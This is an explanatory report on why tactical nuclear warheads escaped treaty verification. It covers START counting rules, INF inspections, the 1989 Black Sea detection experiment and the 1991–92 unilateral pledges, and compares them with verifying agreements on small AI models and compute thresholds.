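# Tactical nuclear weapons and small AI models: verification and what agreements leave out

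## What are tactical nuclear weapons and small AI models, and what does verification mean?

A tactical nuclear weapon is meant for use on a battlefield or within one region, unlike the strategic weapons that the United States and Russia can use to strike each other's territory. Treaties have limited strategic weapons, but none has limited tactical warheads as such. In 1991 and 1992 the two countries cut thousands of tactical warheads through parallel public pledges, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which were not legally binding and provided for no inspections. Similarly, most proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would regulate very large training runs or very large collections of chips but leave out small models, which one person can copy and run at home. How much the nuclear experience can teach about AI depends on what the parties would have to check in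 each case.

### Warheads, delivery vehicles and the word "tactical"

A warhead is the part of a weapon that contains the nuclear explosive. The missile, aircraft, ship or gun that carries it to its target is the delivery vehicle. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) points out that past treaties restricted strategic warheads only indirectly, by limiting their delivery vehicles, and left tactical warheads outside formal verification. Many tactical delivery vehicles are "dual-capable", meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so counting launchers does not reliably show how many nuclear warheads there are.

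Military doctrine distinguishes strategic from tactical nuclear use by purpose. The US Defense Department defines a strategic mission as one that aims to destroy an enemy's capacity and will to make war, and tactical use as support for a military operation of limited scope, usually within the area of fighting (definitions reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, 2022). Range is easier to observe than purpose, but there is no agreed figure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* gives the usual US–Russian limits as 500 km for land-based missiles and 600 km for weapons launched from aircraft or ships, and adds that France classifies all its deployed weapons as strategic. Zarimpas, in *Tactical nuclear weapons*, sets the limit at 5,500 km.

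Any such figure also misclassifies some weapons. Early Soviet submarine missiles flew only about 500 miles but had strategic targets, because the submarines patrolled close to the American coast. Explosive power doesn't separate tactical from strategic weapons any better. Zarimpas puts the smallest tactical yields at 0.3 kilotons, but one American bomb intended for tactical missions reaches 170 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. James Mattis, then US defense secretary, told Congress in 2018 that he did not believe tactical nuclear weapons existed, because any nuclear use would change a war strategically.

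Most analysts avoid these difficulties by defining a tactical weapon, or "nonstrategic" weapon in official language, as any nuclear weapon that the US–Russian strategic treaties do not count. This definition describes the weapons poorly, but it suits a study of agreements because it identifies what those treaties left out. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), so the definition now relies on categories from lapsed treaties.

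### From bombs to backpacks

The treaties left out many kinds of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the two countries between them fielded bombs for fighter aircraft, short-range ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, artillery shells, torpedoes, anti-submarine depth charges, anti-aircraft missiles, and mines for blocking an advancing army. The American stock has shrunk to about 230 weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2022 figure, with around 100 of them at air bases in Europe.

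Russia's arsenal is larger and more varied. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 1,794 warheads: 767 for the navy, 488 for the air force, 232 for ground-based missiles and 307 for air, missile and coastal defence. They have low confidence in the total because Russia publishes nothing to check it against. The US State Department's list of Russian types also includes nuclear mines, which none of those four groups covers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the mines may be retired weapons waiting to be dismantled.

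A few types were small enough for one or two soldiers to carry. The smallest the US military fielded was the Davy Crockett, a projectile for a portable or jeep-mounted launcher. According to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*, the round weighed 76 pounds (34 kg), was 30 inches (76 cm) long, and was in service with the US Army from 1961 to 1971. The Special Atomic Demolition Munition, a nuclear mine of similar size, was in service from 1964 until 1988 or 1989 (Brookings gives both years). The complete unit weighed less than 163 pounds (74 kg), according to Brookings' *Atomic Demolition Munitions*. A medium version, in service from 1965 to 1986, weighed up to 400 pounds (181 kg), too much for two people to carry far.

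The Soviet counterparts are less certain. The Congressional Research Service states without qualification that the Soviet Union deployed devices that fitted into a suitcase-sized container. *Suitcase Nukes* (2002), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is more cautious, and its caution deserves more weight because it examines the evidence piece by piece. It accepts that Soviet engineering troops had nuclear mines, some perhaps portable, with an often-cited weight of 90 kg. It describes the existence of anything smaller as plausible but not established. If such devices existed, they probably measured about 60 by 40 by 20 cm and weighed 30 kg or more. Nearly all the public information about them dates from a few months in 1997 and 1998, after the retired general Alexander Lebed claimed that Russia had lost track of dozens of them, a claim he later withdrew.

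### Authentication and completeness

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The parties usually begin with declarations of what each holds and where. They then check the declarations through data exchanges, on-site inspections, and "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites and sensors, which it can use without entering the other's territory.

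Verification involves authentication, which means confirming that a declared object is what its owner says it is, and completeness, which means confirming that nothing relevant has been left undeclared. Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and promises to hand back every key. The landlord can authenticate the returned keys by trying each one in the lock, but this won't show whether the tenant has kept another key or had a copy cut. The landlord needs other evidence to check that, perhaps a locksmith's records, or must accept the uncertainty.

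Nuclear inspectors are in much the same position. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) says the biggest challenge to cooperative verification is a country that appears to cooperate while secretly keeping an undeclared stockpile or continuing production. It also concludes that any monitoring system leaves some uncertainty. Governments therefore have to decide how large a hidden stockpile they could tolerate and how likely they want to be to find one.

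A rule's verification gap is the difference between what it covers and what the parties can check. The gap was close to total in the pledges of 1991–92. Zarimpas observes that tactical warheads are the only warheads the two powers ever agreed to eliminate, and the powers made no arrangements for verification or even for transparency. Negotiators can avoid a gap by writing a rule that covers only what they can check, but this leaves everything outside the rule unregulated.

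### Models, weights and training

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The values the parameters take on through learning are the model's weights. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

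Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, by far the most expensive stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions. Another method, distillation, trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

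Running a finished model, called "inference", does not change its weights. It requires the file of weights, the program and a machine with enough memory. Anyone who has the file can therefore run or fine-tune the model without asking the developer. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

### Measuring training

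Policy proposals usually measure training by "compute", the amount of arithmetic it takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens a training run's compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would correspond to the car's speed.

A simple rule gives a good estimate. For each token that the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Hence:

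training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 27 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Running the model requires only the first two operations per parameter, or about 54 billion FLOP for each token. The finished model would have to process 60 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did.

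The estimate, like most published figures, covers only the final pre-training run, but there is no agreed standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the European Union's AI Act also counts the compute used for other work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice matters a good deal for distilled models, because a model distilled from a much larger one can have a low figure even though much of its ability comes from the larger model's training.

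### Three senses of "small"

People call a model small because it took little compute to train, because its file is small, or because it runs on modest hardware. A model that meets one of these criteria often meets the others, but not always, so an agreement that relies on one may miss models that are small only by another.

The 27-billion-parameter model is small by file size and by the hardware it needs, but training it took a lot of compute. Stored at two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 54 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, they fill about 13.5 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. Training the model took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about a thousand years at 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a strong consumer graphics card can sustain. This training compute can't be inferred from the file size. If the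 developer had stopped after one trillion tokens, training would have used a twentieth of the compute and produced a file of the same size.

A larger model can also take less compute to train. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and the rule counts only that part. A model with 500 billion parameters that used 20 billion at a time and trained on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the 27-billion-parameter model took, but the file would be more than eighteen times as large. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 250 gigabytes, so the model would be easy to carry off on a cheap portable drive but hard to run on an ordinary home computer, which has far less memory than that.

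Whether people can run a model they have depends on their hardware, so it is most useful to define a "small model" as one that runs on a single consumer machine, and to state its training compute separately. None of these sizes measures ability directly. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithms improve enough to match a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate holds, a model of a given size and training compute will be able to do more each year.

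### Agreements on compute and agreements on weights

An international agreement could regulate AI through either computing power or model weights. A compute-based agreement limits chips or training runs. It might forbid training above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which the rule applies, or require governments to declare and monitor large clusters of chips. Drafters often state chip capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A weight-based agreement restricts holding, transferring or publicly releasing the model files themselves.

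Inspectors would look for quite different things under compute-based and weight-based agreements. Under a compute-based agreement, they would look for hardware and the activity it is used for, which in the case of the 27-billion-parameter model ends when training ends. Under a weight-based agreement, they would try to account for every copy of a 54-gigabyte file from then on, for as long as any copy exists.

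International agreements of either kind exist only as proposals. Governments have so far set compute thresholds only in domestic or European law, mainly to trigger duties such as reporting and safety evaluations. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order that had introduced the first such threshold, and California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have set another.

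## Why is a small warhead harder to verify than a missile?

For half a century the United States and Russia limited strategic warheads by limiting large objects that satellites can photograph, chiefly missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers. They agreed how many warheads each would count as carrying, and did not rely on radiation measurements to count them. The method worked because the launchers had few other uses. A howitzer that can fire a nuclear shell looks like any other howitzer, and a nuclear mine has no launcher, so for most tactical weapons inspectors would have to check the warheads directly. Physicists can do that reasonably well when the owner presents a warhead for inspection, but it is much harder to show that the owner has no others.

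### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The early agreements covered only what each side could observe from outside. In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so they banned nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, where distant sensors could detect them. Their first limits on strategic missile launchers, in 1972, also relied entirely on national technical means. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, add that negotiators counted launchers partly because they worried most about a surprise attack, in which warheads in storage could not be used.

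START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, used a rule to turn launchers into a warhead total. Under the text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each side could deploy 1,600 missiles and bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads attributed to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains how the count worked. Each side counted the other's silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, and assumed that every launcher held a missile. It then looked up the number of warheads that an agreed database attributed to that type of missile or bomber, multiplied, and added up the results:

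warheads counted = sum over all types of (launchers of that type × warheads attributed to that type)

For most missiles, the attributed number was the largest number of warheads the owner had tested on that type. Release manoeuvres in flight tests also counted, even if the missile released nothing. A country therefore couldn't rehearse releasing ten warheads, drop only three, and have the missile count as three.

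The treaty also set when a new weapon began to count, using moments that an outsider had some chance of observing. A silo counted once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes counted from the day the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber from the day its airframe left the assembly building. After that, a launcher counted even when it was empty. The US Navy converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons but left their missile compartments in place, so under START they still counted as 768 nuclear warheads (4 submarines × 24 tubes × 8 warheads). To remove a silo from the count, its owner had to dig it out to a depth of eight metres or destroy it with explosives to a depth of six.

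The *New START Treaty*, signed in 2010, came closer to counting real warheads. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. For missiles, each side declared how many re-entry vehicles were actually mounted. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and pick one missile to check. At a bomber base they could pick three aircraft.

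The negotiators still assigned each bomber an arbitrary count of one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

| Delivery vehicle | Warheads counted under START | Warheads counted under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | The number attributed to its type | The number mounted on that missile |
| US bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 for each of the first 150 (capacity up to 20) | 1 |
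| Soviet or Russian bomber equipped for the same | 8 for each of the first 180 (capacity up to 16) | 1 |
| Other nuclear bomber | 1 (capacity 16 or more) | 1 |

The bomber rule made the official total inaccurate by design, but both sides understood the inaccuracy and accepted it. They cared more about being able to detect any large change in each other's forces.

Checks on a few missiles could deter cheating on many. Suppose a country put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year. They would have a 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, chance of missing every overloaded missile, and so a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. However, inspectors drew their sample from declared missiles at declared bases. Inspections, however many there were, could not select a warhead in an undeclared bunker, and New START did not limit stored warheads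 anyway.

### Eliminating shorter-range missiles

Short range alone did not prevent verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and inspectors watched the two countries destroy them. All of these missiles were tactical by the widest range limit that analysts use. The U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987) gives the total as 2,692 missiles, and Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 as American and 1,846 as Soviet.

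Inspectors under the INF Treaty first visited the declared sites to confirm the starting numbers. They then witnessed the eliminations, checked that bases had closed, and kept the right to make short-notice visits for ten years after the three-year elimination period. The total ban made their work easier because a single banned missile would have proved a violation. Under a numerical limit, an inspector who finds a missile has to work out whether it is one of the permitted ones.

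One Soviet missile, the SS-25, did cause trouble because it closely resembled the banned SS-20 from the outside. The treaty permitted the SS-25, but the same plant at Votkinsk in the Urals had made both. According to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, American negotiators therefore insisted on stationing inspectors at the plant gate. START later used the same method. A fence surrounded the plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage had to leave through one gate, where inspectors could weigh and measure its load. One of the Americans at Votkinsk found the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

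Gate monitoring works for missiles because most vehicles are too small to carry a missile stage, and inspectors can ignore them. A Davy Crockett nuclear round would fit in the boot of a car, so inspectors looking for one would have to stop every car.

The INF Treaty also did not require the warheads themselves to be destroyed. It required the destruction of the missile's nose, or front section, "minus nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" (quoted in Nikolai Sokov, *Strengthening the 1991 Declarations*, 2002), so the owner could remove the nuclear device first and keep it. Sokov, who took part in the INF and START negotiations, wanted inspectors to track the fissile material as well.

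The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations, but its inspections have a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START and found no known major failure. Such a review would miss any violation that nobody discovered, but a few attempts at serious violations did come to light, including one to develop a banned type of missile.

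### Guns, mines and look-alike missiles

START's counting rule depends on the assumption that a launcher carries nuclear warheads. Sokov points out that this assumption fails for tactical weapons, because all or nearly all of their delivery systems can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Where a system must be modified to carry a nuclear warhead, it is hard to check whether the modification has been made.

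Suppose an army has 2,000 howitzers that can fire nuclear shells, and 300 such shells. The official total would be 2,000 if the treaty attributed one warhead to each gun, and zero if it attributed none. Negotiators could pick a fraction that gives 300, but the army could then double its stock of nuclear shells without altering any guns, and the official total would stay the same. The rule can't be applied to nuclear mines at all, because soldiers carry them to the site or bring them by truck, so there is no launcher to count.

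The strategic treaties had rules for dual-capable aircraft. Under New START, a nuclear bomber had to be distinguishable from a conventional bomber of the same type, and the two could not normally share a base. START presumed that any type of long-range air-launched cruise missile first tested from a bomber before the end of 1988 was nuclear, and conventional types tested later had to look different. These rules suit a modest number of aircraft at known airfields. They would be much harder to apply to artillery, because the same gun fires both nuclear and conventional shells and moves with the troops.

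Sea-launched cruise missiles are hard to verify because the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical, almost any ship can carry them, and their manufacture and testing are hard to monitor, according to *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990). The dispute over these missiles held up the START talks until September 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it aside.

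Each government's technical argument suited its interests. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) report in *The Black Sea Experiment* that American officials considered limits on sea-launched cruise missiles impossible to verify, because a country could make, store and deploy them inconspicuously. The United States was also ahead in deploying them, and its navy opposed any arrangement that would bring Soviet inspectors aboard or reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons. The Soviet government, which wanted limits, argued that inspectors could verify them and proposed a joint experiment. Sokov counts the difficulty of verification, along with political reasons, among the key reasons the two countries settled for parallel declarations on tactical weapons in 1991.

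### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried to detect a real warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, at anchor off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the tests with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Navy had removed all but one of the ship's cruise missiles and told the visitors which launch tube held the last one.

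The tests relied on the radioactivity of the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a precise detector can tell uranium-235 or plutonium-239 from other sources. Weapon plutonium also contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons.

The American team placed a germanium gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead. Their hosts had allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. Cochran admits in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that he and Fetter got about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods. The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck some 30 metres away. The gamma-ray energies showed that both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 were present.

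The signal faded quickly with distance. Fetter and his co-authors attributed about 22 of the 393 counts a second to background radiation, leaving about 371 from the warhead. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so at ten times the distance, a little over seven metres, only a hundredth of that would reach the detector, or fewer than four counts a second. They estimated that the background on the ship varied by about a factor of two from place to place, enough to hide a signal that weak. A larger detector or a longer measurement would not have solved this. Looking only for the characteristic energies of uranium and plutonium avoids most of the background, but even then the team estimated that its equipment had a range of about four metres.

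A team from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute detected the warhead from further away with neutron counters on helicopters. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones along its length and set each zone's detection threshold at three standard deviations above the expected background. On a pass at about 30 metres, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7. On the closer pass, a zone without a warhead also exceeded its threshold, by 0.01 counts a second, and the team marked it "may be".

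Two other Soviet instruments failed. One, on a vessel alongside, detected the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel but not the warhead. The other, a gamma-ray telescope on a truck, detected nothing from the shore at Yalta, though its operators reported that it had located the warhead from 40 feet (12 metres) in port a few days earlier. Before the experiment, one Soviet academician had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. The results fit the estimate in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) of a detection range of tens of metres for an ordinary warhead without shielding.

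The conditions favoured detection because the launcher stood in the open above the deck, without shielding, and the Americans knew where to put their detector. A layer of tungsten inside the tube could have hidden the gamma rays, though an inspector might have spotted the layer by eye or by passing gamma rays through the tube. Scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that their methods would probably miss a shielded warhead or one stored near a nuclear reactor. The experiment is good evidence that inspectors can confirm a declared warhead at close range, but it suggests they would struggle to find a hidden one.

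### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Close measurement can also reveal too much. Fetter and his colleagues concluded that their spectrum revealed nothing sensitive about the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had compared the spectrum with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of the Soviet warhead. He did not think this harmed Soviet security. A government would want stronger assurance than his opinion before admitting inspectors, especially inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping such a country to build them.

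Mayhew and colleagues describe two main ways to limit what inspectors learn. In one, the attribute method, the parties agree in advance on a few properties that a warhead must have, such as gamma-ray or neutron emissions within certain ranges. An object passes if every measurement falls within its range. The ranges are difficult to set, because narrow ones reveal details of the design and wide ones make it easier to pass off some other radioactive object as a warhead.

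With the template method, inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead and learn only whether the two match. This can catch subtler fakes, but only if the reference is genuine, which radiation measurements can't establish without a standard to compare them with. Inspectors might instead choose the reference at random from the declared stockpile, or preferably from weapons in service, since a country that armed its own missiles with fakes would weaken its defences.

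Either method usually needs an information barrier, which is hardware or software that processes the raw measurements and shows the inspectors only the result, such as a green or red light. A sensor can also serve as its own barrier if its makers deliberately keep it too coarse to record design details. But the host fears that the equipment secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. So both sides must be able to examine the equipment, and neither can let the other be alone with it afterwards.

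The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took up this problem in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. They developed an attribute system with information barriers, so that inspectors could confirm key properties of weapon material without seeing the secret data. Their approaches covered only plutonium, and the project lost political support before they had resolved how inspectors could trust the equipment.

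Zero-knowledge methods try to avoid recording the secret. They let the host prove a statement, such as "this object matches the reference", without revealing anything else. In a simplified version, a genuine warhead would add 30, 70 and 50 counts to three detectors placed around it. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 70, 30 and 50 counts, so that a genuine warhead brings each one to 100. The inspectors see three equal totals and can't work out the original figures. A fake that added 30, 60 and 50 counts would leave one detector at 90.

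The host might try to load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets, and the inspectors randomly choose which goes on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A cheating host then has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance over ten rounds. Mayhew and colleagues find the approach promising but warn that its complexity could make it awkward to use and that negotiators are unfamiliar with it.

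Besides taking measurements, inspectors have to follow a warhead through a weapons plant without seeing what happens to it. Sokov describes a procedure based on one that the Russian weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk developed under an American contract. Inspectors search the dismantling room while it is empty and seal all exits except those they can watch. They leave while technicians take the warhead apart, then return to observe the fissile material, perhaps in a closed container, and the warhead's empty outer shell. The material then goes to a monitored store, where it is checked in.

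Britain and Norway worked on such procedures from 2007 to 2015, in one of the first attempts by a nuclear-armed country and one without nuclear weapons to plan the dismantling of a warhead together. The United States and Sweden then joined them in a partnership that ran exercises until 2019, partly on information barriers and on managed access, which lets inspectors into a sensitive site while keeping some things out of their sight. A much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has studied the stages of a weapon's life since 2014. This work has produced procedures and some fairly mature equipment. But no treaty has yet used any of the systems designed to identify a warhead without revealing its secrets, so nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

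### Finding warheads that nobody declared

All of these methods begin with an object that its owner has presented. If the owner holds back some warheads, better detectors help only when inspectors already have a good idea where to look.

On the Black Sea figures, a detector that can identify a warhead from four metres covers a circle of about 50 square metres. Searching one square kilometre of open ground, at ten minutes per position, would take about 20,000 measurements and nearly 140 days of continuous work. A helicopter that detected neutrons from 76 metres on either side would cover a strip about 150 metres wide. It would have to fly more than 110 million kilometres to cover Russia once, and it could still miss a shielded or deeply buried warhead. Inspectors would instead rely on intelligence to choose a few suspicious places, so they could be no more confident in the result than in the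 intelligence.

Sokov is more hopeful. He proposed giving inspectors the right to visit suspect sites, and expected that they would rarely need it because warhead storage sites have "unique signatures". This is reasonable for a reserve of several hundred warheads, which would need secure and permanent storage, but less convincing for a handful of small ones, which a country could keep in an ordinary military building if it accepted worse security.

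Inspectors built up a fairly complete picture of missiles, but only over many years and with the help of monitoring at factory gates. The Congressional Research Service attributes America's confidence in its count of Russia's mobile missiles to fifteen years of START, when the United States tracked the missiles as they entered and left the force. No inspectors kept a similar count of tactical warheads leaving the plants, so a new agreement would have to start from the total the owner declared, which the other side could compare only with intelligence estimates. A 5 per cent error in the current independent estimate of Russia's tactical arsenal would be about 90 warheads, almost as many as the United States keeps in Europe.

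The IAEA's experience with civilian nuclear material shows how different checking declared material can be from finding undeclared facilities. For decades its inspectors mainly did the first, at declared sites. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, which was under inspection, had been running a secret weapons programme. Baker found that the agency's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that the stronger version introduced after the Iraq discovery has had no known major failure.

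South Africa is the most encouraging case. After it voluntarily gave up its nuclear weapons, it let IAEA inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they reconstructed the programme's history and verified that all its weapons work had been identified and had stopped. But South Africa had no remaining arsenal to protect and wanted to be believed. A government that kept hundreds of warheads would be unlikely to open every site to a rival, because what the inspectors learned could also help the rival choose targets.

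The problem also gets worse as disarmament proceeds. Mayhew and colleagues point out that 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than 10 per cent of 100. A country that secretly kept 400 warheads would add little to an arsenal of thousands, but if everyone else had disarmed completely, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive.

### Tracking warheads, with or without a treaty

Some proposals postpone the question of whether each declared object is a warhead. Mayhew and colleagues describe one called the Warhead Passport, devised at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Each country would declare its warheads and their locations, and tags, seals and sensors would show whether any item had left its permitted locations. The system would not prove that a sealed container held a warhead, but a country that filled its containers with dummies would have to keep its account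 consistent with everything the other side already knew about its bases and movements. Under Perry's 2025 proposal for cryptographic data exchange, each side would also hand over scrambled records that it could not change afterwards and would have to open selectively when challenged.

Much of the monitoring could be remote. Sokov's plan would put sensors around each storage site and at its gate, so that foreign inspectors would not have to live there. Warheads could leave only in small numbers and after advance notice. Inspectors would visit former storage sites once, at the start, to confirm they were empty. He also recommended including strategic warheads, because otherwise a country could claim that an unannounced shipment of tactical warheads was strategic, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this. American officials have also considered an agreement on all warheads. The Congressional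 Research Service judged in February 2026 that such an agreement would probably require intrusive verification.

Negotiators may need practice before they can attempt an agreement on verifying warheads. Mayhew and colleagues report on a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers that included a simulated negotiation over how to verify the warheads themselves. The United Nations expects a new group of technical experts on disarmament verification to begin work in 2027.

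Governments could do some of this without a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, experts have suggested voluntary exchanges of data and political promises not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors. Satellites can observe the roads and buildings at a known storage site without the owner's permission, but they can't count the warheads inside, and they are less useful for monitoring warheads than missiles. Voluntary figures would therefore be hard to check. Sokov thought even unverified totals could build some confidence at first, provided the countries also gave warning before moving warheads towards their launchers. In January 2000 the United States proposed an exchange of data on all warheads. Russia reacted badly, partly because the proposal included no such warning about the American weapons in Europe.

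## Why were the 1991–92 cuts made without a treaty or inspections?

The US government decided against formal verification of the tactical cuts almost as soon as President George H. W. Bush announced them. In a fact sheet issued the next day, included in the US Department of Defense's *Reducing the United States Nuclear Arsenal* (1991), officials wrote that for short-range and naval weapons "we do not envision any formal verification regime". They were willing to discuss confidence-building measures. For the strategic missiles in the same announcement, they planned to use satellites and on-site inspections once START was in force. The tactical cuts went unverified only partly because small warheads are harder to check than missiles. The United States also did not take up a Soviet offer to negotiate a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons.

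### From the August coup to the January speeches

By the summer of 1991 the Cold War was nearly over. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved, and the United States and the Soviet Union had finished destroying their INF missiles. On 31 July Bush and the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed START. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

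In August, senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within about three days, but it alarmed Washington. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) quotes one scholar's judgement that the coup led to a "loss of civilian control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal". Bush later said he did not believe the risk of a nuclear attack had risen during those days, but he thought more could be done to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely.

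At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, Bush asked his defense secretary, Dick Cheney, for a plan for cuts that the Soviet Union could match quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Cheney first proposed taking tactical nuclear weapons off the navy's ships and submarines. Bush found this too narrow and asked for a plan that covered tactical weapons in general. Cheney brought him one on 16 September.

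Very few people worked on the package. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* cites Susan Koch, who wrote a history of the initiatives, as saying that the State Department had no part in the decision until the last moment. It also reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, proposed eliminating every tactical naval nuclear weapon, including cruise missiles, which went further than Bush eventually did. Civilians in Cheney's office insisted on keeping many of the cruise-missile warheads in storage, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

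On 27 September, an American diplomat in Moscow briefed Gorbachev on the planned cuts, and Bush then telephoned him. According to the transcript published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev said that much needed clarifying and that he could answer only "in principle", but that his answer was positive. Bush also contacted NATO allies and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, which was still a Soviet republic. That evening he announced the cuts on television and made clear that the United States would carry them out whether or not the Soviet Union followed.

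Bidgood and Revill suggest that this personal contact may have helped. In 1985, Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan only a day before publicly announcing a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, and American officials took the offer as propaganda. In 1991 Gorbachev had to overcome similar suspicions in Moscow, where many senior officials doubted that Bush was sincere. A small team from the defence and foreign ministries drafted the Soviet reply, which Gorbachev gave on television on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech.

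The Soviet Union broke up in December. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced a second round of cuts, nearly all of them to strategic programmes such as the B-2 bomber. Yeltsin replied the next day, repeating Gorbachev's tactical pledges with small changes. For several types of weapon that Gorbachev had promised to destroy only in part, Yeltsin said what fraction would be destroyed.

### What each side pledged

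Together, the speeches amounted to these pledges on tactical weapons:

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all: about 1,000 shells and 700 warheads for the Lance missile in Europe, and another 400 shells and warheads in the United States | Destroy all |
| Nuclear mines | None left in service | Destroy all |
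| Weapons on surface ships, on attack submarines and for land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy about half, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy a third, store the rest |
| Air-defence missile warheads | No separate pledge | Withdraw all, destroy half, store the rest |
| Bombs and missiles for other tactical aircraft | No cut in either speech | Destroy half, and store the rest if the United States did the same |

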